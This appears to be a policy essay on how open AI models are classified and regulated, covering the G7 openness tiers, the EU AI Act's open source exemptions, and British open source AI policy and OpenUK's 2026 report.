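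How open DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model released in January 2025, appears depends on the measure. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, a recognised open source licence, so R1 does very well on any test of who may use it. But DeepSeek did not share the training data, and R1 does not meet the Open Source AI Definition. On Stanford's transparency index, the company scored 32 out of 100 in December 2025, below the average of 41 and far below IBM's 95.

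In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 group of rich democracies agreed a non-binding scheme that makes such differences easier to name. The G7 (2026) described openness as a spectrum and divided it into four tiers:

| Tier | What the developer releases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, all code and all training data, under an open source licence | OLMo, if every part has such a licence |
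| Open Source AI | The same, but with a detailed description of any data that cannot be shared | A medical model trained on private records |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and the code to run them, under an open source licence | DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and the code to run them, under a licence with restrictions | Llama 2 |

The examples apply the G7's criteria, but the G7 did not make these classifications itself. The scheme ranks Llama 2 below R1 because of Llama 2's licence. "Weights available" describes Llama 2 more plainly than "open innovation".

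The scheme supports OpenUK's 2023 argument that openness comes in shades. But it weakens OpenUK's claim that the Open Source AI Definition "did not gain support", since the ministers kept "Open Source AI" as a category and largely followed that definition. The Open Source Initiative (2026) spent three months helping to draft the text. The ministers were stricter than the definition about data. Developers may withhold it only when sharing is legally or technically impossible, which partly addresses the critics' objections.

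A year earlier Maffulli had called open source a binary gate and rejected the idea of a spectrum, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). The G7 scheme accommodates both views by placing a gate partway along the spectrum. Legislators usually need such a gate because they have to specify which companies a duty applies to.

### The EU AI Act's exemptions

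The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 exempts some open source developers from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from providing documentation to companies that build on their models. To qualify, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must release the model under a "free and open-source licence" that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Article 54 also exempts such developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

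All developers must still adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission (2025) reasoned in its guidelines that people can learn little from an open licence about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so openness does not justify an exemption from these duties.

The exemptions do not apply to a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is just as capable. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer may argue that its model is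 not dangerous enough to count.

Some of these duties are a poor fit for open models. The Commission can require a developer to recall a model from the market, which is impossible once people have downloaded it. Protecting the weights from theft also achieves little once the developer has published them.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users, so the 700-million-user clause would rule out a new model released on Llama 2's terms. The ban on using its outputs to improve other models would probably rule it out too, because the Commission accepts few limits on use beyond requirements to credit the author and share derivatives on similar terms. The Commission does allow proportionate safety restrictions based on objective criteria, so parts of Meta's acceptable use policy might comply.

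A new model under Apache 2.0 or MIT passes the licence test, but its developer must also publish the required information and make no charge for access. Optional paid support is acceptable. The duties then fall as follows:

| Duty | Apache 2.0 or MIT, no systemic risk | Llama-type licence, no systemic risk | Any licence, systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
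| Documentation for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative for a foreign developer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

The EU's test is looser than the Open Source AI Definition, because a developer can qualify without publishing its training code or a full account of its data. It is also looser than the Open Source Definition, which forbids restrictions on what software is used for, even for safety. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, the Mozilla co-founder Baker (2026) wanted an official body to check claims to the exemptions against published criteria, to prevent open washing. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, by academic lawyers, also identified possible loopholes in the treatment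 of open source models.

### Did the Act come too early?

OpenUK approved of the phrase "free and open source" when the Act was still a proposal. It thought legislators might have chosen the words to avoid the confusion that Llama 2 had caused, and expected them to rely on the recognised Open Source Definition. Commercial restrictions do disqualify a licence, as OpenUK expected, but the Commission wrote its own test instead of using that definition, and allowed safety limits.

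OpenUK's warnings that prescriptive law dates quickly and that complex rules favour large companies also apply to the Act. The Act partly avoids the risk of regulatory capture by placing its heaviest duties for AI models on the developers of the most powerful ones. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually does not take on the developer's duties, because the Commission applies them only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. But a volunteer group that trains its own general-purpose model still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training content.

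By July 2026 OpenUK had concluded that the Act, like the Open Source AI Definition, may have been "too early an attempt to build structure". OpenUK called enforcement doubtful and pointed to the Digital Omnibus, a law that simplifies the Act and postpones some of its requirements. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope (2026).

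The EU's negotiators said the changes would make compliance easier while keeping the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. They wanted the extra time to put standards and support in place. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reported that Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, had argued when the guidelines came out that legal certainty helps companies "innovate with confidence".

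The delay supports OpenUK's view of the high-risk rules, because legislators set a deadline before companies had the standards they needed to meet it. It is much weaker evidence about the rules for models, which the new high-risk dates do not affect. The European Commission can fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026, according to its guidelines. Developers of models already on the EU market before August 2025, including Llama 2 and DeepSeek R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which were due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

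## UK AI strategy, sovereignty and a national open source foundation, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute published Inspect, its software for testing language models, under the open source MIT licence. A tester supplies a set of tasks, such as chemistry questions or hacking exercises, and a method of marking the answers. Inspect gives the tasks to the model, records the replies and calculates a score. Laboratories that run the same test in Inspect can compare their results more easily than if each had written its own software.

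Brock, who had called the release of Inspect "a stroke of genius" in Computing, explained why in BetaNews' *A practical solution to the AI challenge*. An AI company has to connect any test to its internal systems, and can build that connection itself if it can read the code. The Institute had said it could not test every model, but other organisations could use Inspect to test their own. Brock also expected people who wanted a testing platform to start from the British one, which could make it the global standard.

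She stressed that this was "traditional open sourcing of software" and did not make any AI model open. But on the same day Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised "a very high bar for any restrictions on open source" and said the government was not legislating on AI. Brock welcomed both announcements as a practical alternative to the EU AI Act.

According to OpenUK, the Institute has used Inspect to examine frontier models, and its tests in early 2026 showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish on its own. Brock's larger hope of a global standard depends on who else adopts the software. Inspect can make safety rules cheaper to follow, but it can't replace them, because a free test doesn't oblige a company to run it, publish the result or hold back a model that fails.

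### From the Open Manifesto to the Paris summit

OpenUK launched its Open Manifesto report hours before polls closed in the July 2024 general election, according to ITPro's *New UK government should embrace open source, says industry non-profit* (2024). OpenUK asked the next government to build open source skills, help the public sector use open source well, and "open and share AI's algorithms, and scientific insights". Brock said there was "no AI future in the UK without it having an open heart", as Digitalisation World's *OpenUK launches "The Open Manifesto"* (2024) reported. The request on AI was the vaguest of the three, since most of the algorithms belong to companies and OpenUK did not propose to compel them. Mike Bracken, a former government digital director, was more specific in the same report, calling for a central standards body to drive the use of open source across the public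 sector.

The Labour government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, with targets for computing capacity, data sharing and the use of AI in public services. OpenUK later wrote that open source was "glaringly missing" from it. Without a policy on openness, departments tend to buy from their existing suppliers. Tom Wilkinson, the Scottish Government's chief data officer, told OpenUK that Microsoft Copilot was the main general-purpose AI tool in Scotland's public sector because of existing contracts. He doubted that anyone there was yet choosing between more and less open AI for live services.

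Brock attended the Paris AI Action Summit the next month, and OpenUK published an update on AI openness from the summit and another in July. OpenUK noticed that delegates had begun to talk about "public good" AI, meaning AI that serves society at large, and that a new foundation, Current AI, had started work on it. But the summit's final statement did not mention open source, and Britain and the United States declined to sign it. OpenUK says the India summit of February 2026 was the first to mention open source in its statement. The broader term "public good" helps open source advocates find allies, but a government can support public good AI without opening anything, for example by offering patients a free closed model through a health service.

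### Training data and copyright

OpenUK's most specific complaint about British policy concerns AI training data. Much of this data is under copyright, and it is unclear whether a company may copy it for commercial training in Britain without permission. The Intellectual Property Office had called the question "too difficult", according to Digitalisation World, and by July 2026 successive governments had consulted on it without reaching a decision. OpenUK argued that this uncertainty casts doubt on any model trained on public data in the UK. It also objected that politicians treat the dispute as being between the creative industries and AI companies, and forget that researchers and open source developers train models too.

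Writers, musicians and photographers object that publishing a work on the web does not give others the right to use it freely. If companies can train AI models on it freely, its creators lose payment and control, and may have to compete with the resulting models. OpenUK's call for clarity doesn't address this objection, because a law requiring a licence for every work would also be clear.

OpenUK is right that such a law would hurt open developers more than OpenAI, which can afford to pay. British law already lets people copy works for non-commercial research if they have lawful access to them, but this may not protect a university that releases a model for anyone to use commercially, as an open source licence requires. Open developers who publish their training data make it easy for copyright owners to find their own work and sue, while closed developers can keep theirs secret. An exception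 for developers who disclose their data would reduce this risk, but creators would still go unpaid.

### The government's measures of 2026

On 10 June 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced three measures for open source developers. The government's *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026) describes an Open-Source AI Builder Fund that provides computing time worth over £500,000 to the best projects from a weekend hackathon held with the chip company Nvidia. One winning team had built a tool that finds patients who have slipped through gaps in NHS waiting lists. Government engineers would mentor the winners, and ten developers under 30 would join a board, chaired by Narayan, to advise on how people use and develop AI.

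The fund provides 160,000 hours on the specialised processors that run AI, or about 18 processors running for a year. This is enough to turn a prototype into a working service, but far too little to train a large model. Andy Whitehurst of the consultancy Sopra Steria welcomed the measures in ITPro's *The UK is betting big on the power of open source AI* (2026), but said Britain's small market and its constraints on data still put some AI companies off.

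OpenUK called Narayan "actively supportive" of open source. It said the youth board had raised hopes that he would add experienced open source specialists, but it was unsure whether this would survive a change of prime minister in July. Brock had asked ministers in 2024 to listen to "the real experts in the UK's open source business community", and a board of people under 30 only partly met that request. She did not discuss the June measures in her signed introduction to OpenUK's July report.

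The government also set up a Sovereign AI Fund in early 2026. A country has sovereign AI if it can use and control the AI it depends on without another state or company being able to cut it off. According to OpenUK, the fund invests public money like a venture capital firm and also distributes computing time. This suits start-ups, which can sell shares, but many open source projects have no company for it to invest in.

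### What OpenUK counted

OpenUK published *AI Openness: 3 Years on From Llama 2* on 23 July 2026. The report combined interviews and a review of other reports with data from GitHub, which the investment firm Runa Capital helped to analyse. It counted AI projects with at least 1,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again, and assigned each to the country where its owner claims to be. It did the same for agent software.

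| Country | AI projects | Change, June 2023 to June 2026 | Agent projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,131 | roughly doubled, to 1,288 | 265 |
| China | 685 | roughly doubled, to 777 | 126 |
| United Kingdom | 161 | 83 to 184 | 27 |
| Germany | 125 | 95 to 147 | 15 |
| France | 85 | 45 to 97 | 12 |
| India | 67 | 29 to 77 | 14 |

OpenUK gives two totals for each country without explaining why, but Britain comes third in both. OpenUK was careless elsewhere too, naming DeepSeek as the British company that Google bought when it evidently meant DeepMind.

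OpenUK also gives Britain 7.06% of the projects with a known location, which is too high. Its total of 2,279 projects is exactly the sum for the six countries above and Australia, so the figure is Britain's share of those seven countries, not of the world. The number of British projects grew 2.2-fold in three years, but this only matched growth worldwide, and Britain overtook Germany because the number of German projects grew slowly.

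In Lwin's *AI Openness Report* (2026), OpenUK's announcement, Brock said the data showed that Britain was "not well served by throwing money at building new large or frontier models". She said it should concentrate on agent software, infrastructure and developer tools, which she compared to selling picks and shovels in a gold rush. These suited Britain's "short pockets", she said, and "may well be" where the returns are.

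The GitHub data can't support this. Companies mostly publish models on another site, Hugging Face, which doesn't record a model's country of origin, so OpenUK could not compare Britain's strength in models with its strength in tools. The counts also don't show that Britain is especially good at agents, since it has one popular AI project for every seven American ones but only one popular agent project for every ten.

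Stars also measure attention, which may not bring in money. Rohit Ghumare's Agentmemory, which gives coding agents a memory of earlier sessions, gained more than 25,000 stars in five months. It has no paid version, and he told OpenUK that the rewards were to his reputation and career. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that an Austrian developer built in London, had 382,103 stars, but the foundation that runs it is registered in the United States. The foundation's named donors include OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenUK admits that evidence of financial return is limited for both open and closed AI.

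The cost of models gives Brock a better argument. Matt Barker, whose company Bolt MCP sells tools for connecting AI to business data, told OpenUK that Britain lacks the capital, computing power and energy to compete with the United States and China. Britain can also download strong models for free. OpenUK cites an OECD estimate that open-weight models reach about 90% of the performance of comparable closed models at around a fifth of the price.

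Adapting a free model still takes skill. When the London company Locai Labs trained Alibaba's Qwen on Welsh, the model's Welsh improved, but its scores on mathematics, science and safety tests fell by around half. The company says it fixed this by mixing the Welsh material with text the model had generated itself, which helped the model retain its existing abilities. Brock wants Britain to do this kind of work, which costs far less than training a frontier model.

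### A British Linux Foundation

OpenUK wants a national foundation to ensure that Britain benefits from such work. Lwin (2025), in *The UK's future leadership in open source*, traces the idea to a commission from UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, which OpenUK won by competitive tender. OpenUK published the main recommendations in March 2026, including a business incubator or accelerator to work alongside the foundation (Lwin, 2026, *Making the UK the Home of Open Source*).

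The foundation would hold code, standards and datasets built with British public money, and run training and events, according to It's FOSS's *OpenUK Wants Britain to Stop Giving Away Open Source Creations*. It would also distribute public funding for open source. Brock said it should be "not a lab or a policy shop" but a technical base built by experts from the open source community. The Tony Blair Institute, by contrast, wants the government to turn its in-house AI team into an open source lab that adapts models for priorities such as health.

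Her main model is the Linux Foundation in the United States, where competing companies can safely build on a project because no single company owns its name or controls its rules. China set up its OpenAtom Foundation for similar purposes under the national plan of 2020. Brock credits China's success in open AI partly to this kind of planning. But private companies such as DeepSeek trained and released the AI models, so they are weak evidence of what a foundation can do, though OpenAtom may have helped build a community around open source.

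OpenUK's favourite British example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI assistants to other software. Linking ten assistants to fifty tools would take 500 connections without a standard, but only 60 with one, because each assistant and each tool needs just one connection. Two Anthropic engineers created MCP in London, and Anthropic later gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. Brock joked that MCP was entitled to a British passport, and It's FOSS concluded that Britain would have kept MCP if the country had had its own foundation.

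This is doubtful. Anthropic is an American company and paid for the work, so MCP would not have been among the publicly funded projects the foundation was meant to hold. David Soria Parra, one of MCP's creators, told OpenUK that Anthropic wanted a neutral home for the standard so that developers would trust it to stay open. Google and OpenAI had already adopted it. A British foundation would need a reputation for neutrality to compete for such projects, and that would be hard to build if its purpose was to advance British interests.

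The proposal's summary, published in March, also contained no detailed governance structure, budget or timetable, according to The DropTimes' *OpenUK Publishes Proposal for National Foundation to Support UK Open Source Ecosystem*. OpenUK represents many of the experts it wants the government to consult, so ministers have reason to seek other advice on who should run the foundation.

The European Union is taking a broader approach. In its open source strategy of 3 June 2026, it promises money for maintainers of important software and a network of specialist offices across public administrations. OpenUK puts the commitment at €3 billion, but Sachiko Muto, chair of the campaign group OpenForum Europe, gives about €2 billion in the same report. Muto thought the strategy was the best-informed in nearly 20 years but warned that it is not binding. She had helped survey 16 digitally advanced countries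 and found that almost all had open source policies, but that officials often used the exceptions in them. A British foundation could have the same trouble if departments kept buying closed software.

### Open to everyone

Brock acknowledges the main difficulty with her plan, which is that open source helps a country's rivals as well as a company's. In her July introduction she wrote, "For nation states that means global enablement". If Britain barred an American or Chinese company from using the foundation's code while still calling it open source, that would be the open washing she criticises. Yet she also wrote that Britain must stop giving its technologies to others "to hold, manage and monetise".

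These positions are compatible if the foundation keeps control of a project and lets everyone use it. It could own the project's name, decide what goes into each official version and employ the people who know it best. Such control matters. For example, in October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed a group of Russian developers as maintainers, the people who approve changes. They could still contribute, and anyone in Russia could still use the code. But the foundation could not guarantee that British companies would earn the most from its projects, because a large American cloud company could sell the same software to more customers.

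### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the United States government restricted two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to American citizens. It had evidence of a possible way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide. The government let selected American companies use them again from 24 June and lifted the controls on 30 June for every country except China.

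Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who maintains several widely used open source projects, told OpenUK that he could no longer scan his own code for security flaws and had to wait for others to report them. His team switched to DeepSeek, which it could run on its own machines, though at considerable expense.

The episode supports Brock's warning about dependence, because nobody in Washington could have switched off a copy of DeepSeek in Cambridge. It also bears on the safety dispute, because a government used a power of recall that is lost when a model is released openly. If Britain uses models that foreign governments cannot recall, its allies will be unable to recall those models if they prove dangerous.

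Open models also only partly reduce dependence. Madhavapeddy accepted that he had swapped an American supplier for a Chinese one. He can keep the version he has, but he has no right to the next. Alibaba already offers its newest Qwen models only through its own paid service. Even with openly licensed models, data centres still need advanced chips from a handful of suppliers, and the United States has restricted exports of those chips to China.

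### The case for a British model

Madhavapeddy therefore thinks countries must ultimately have their own models, trained on open data. Anastasia Stasenko, who runs the French company Pleias, argued similarly in OpenUK's report that "you cannot rent a substrate and call it sovereignty". She meant that a country still depends on foreign model makers if it only builds applications on their models. Training a model at home would also keep the skills in Britain and give ministers more bargaining power with foreign suppliers.

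Brock's objection is strongest against an attempt to match the best American and Chinese models, which would cost a great deal and might soon fall behind, and weaker against smaller projects. The Indian company Sarvam, with a budget of $50 million, trained two models from scratch on Indian infrastructure and released them under an open source licence. Both work in all 22 of India's official languages. Locai Labs is also training modest-sized models on British-owned computers for national security customers, who need to know exactly what went into the models. Such a model could keep essential services running if foreign suppliers withdrew, though it would not replace Claude for most users.

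The British government has taken a different course from both Brock and Madhavapeddy. According to OpenUK, it has announced an investment in a British frontier model from a consortium called Lumen, and a founding member of Cosine, the company backing it, has indicated that the model will not be open source. The US government would have no direct control over a closed British model, but the model's users would depend on one company.

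### The latest from ministers and from Brock

According to OpenUK, Narayan championed Britain as "the home of open source AI" and recorded a video for the India summit in support of its work. But his June package did not include an open source foundation. In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved the AI minister's post into the Cabinet and broke up the technology department. Computer Weekly's *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation* reported that OpenUK wanted open source to be part of Burnham's plan to rebuild British industry. Brock wrote that Burnham could take back control of the country's technology "only" through open source and AI openness. That claim is too strong, because chips and energy remain obstacles.

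She was more measured in September, when she spoke to Bressers (2026) in *Sovereignty, policy, and OpenUK with Amanda Brock*. She agreed that open source is legally just code with a licence attached, but said that "when people just do that, it doesn't work", depending on what they want to achieve. She recalled pressing the engineer Kelsey Hightower on this at a recent event, where he asked her how she defined success. Companies would measure it in value generated and costs saved, she said, but shareholder value alone is "a bad driver". A national foundation would need to define success before deciding which projects to fund, because one that wanted British companies to earn more would choose differently from one that wanted the whole world to use British code.
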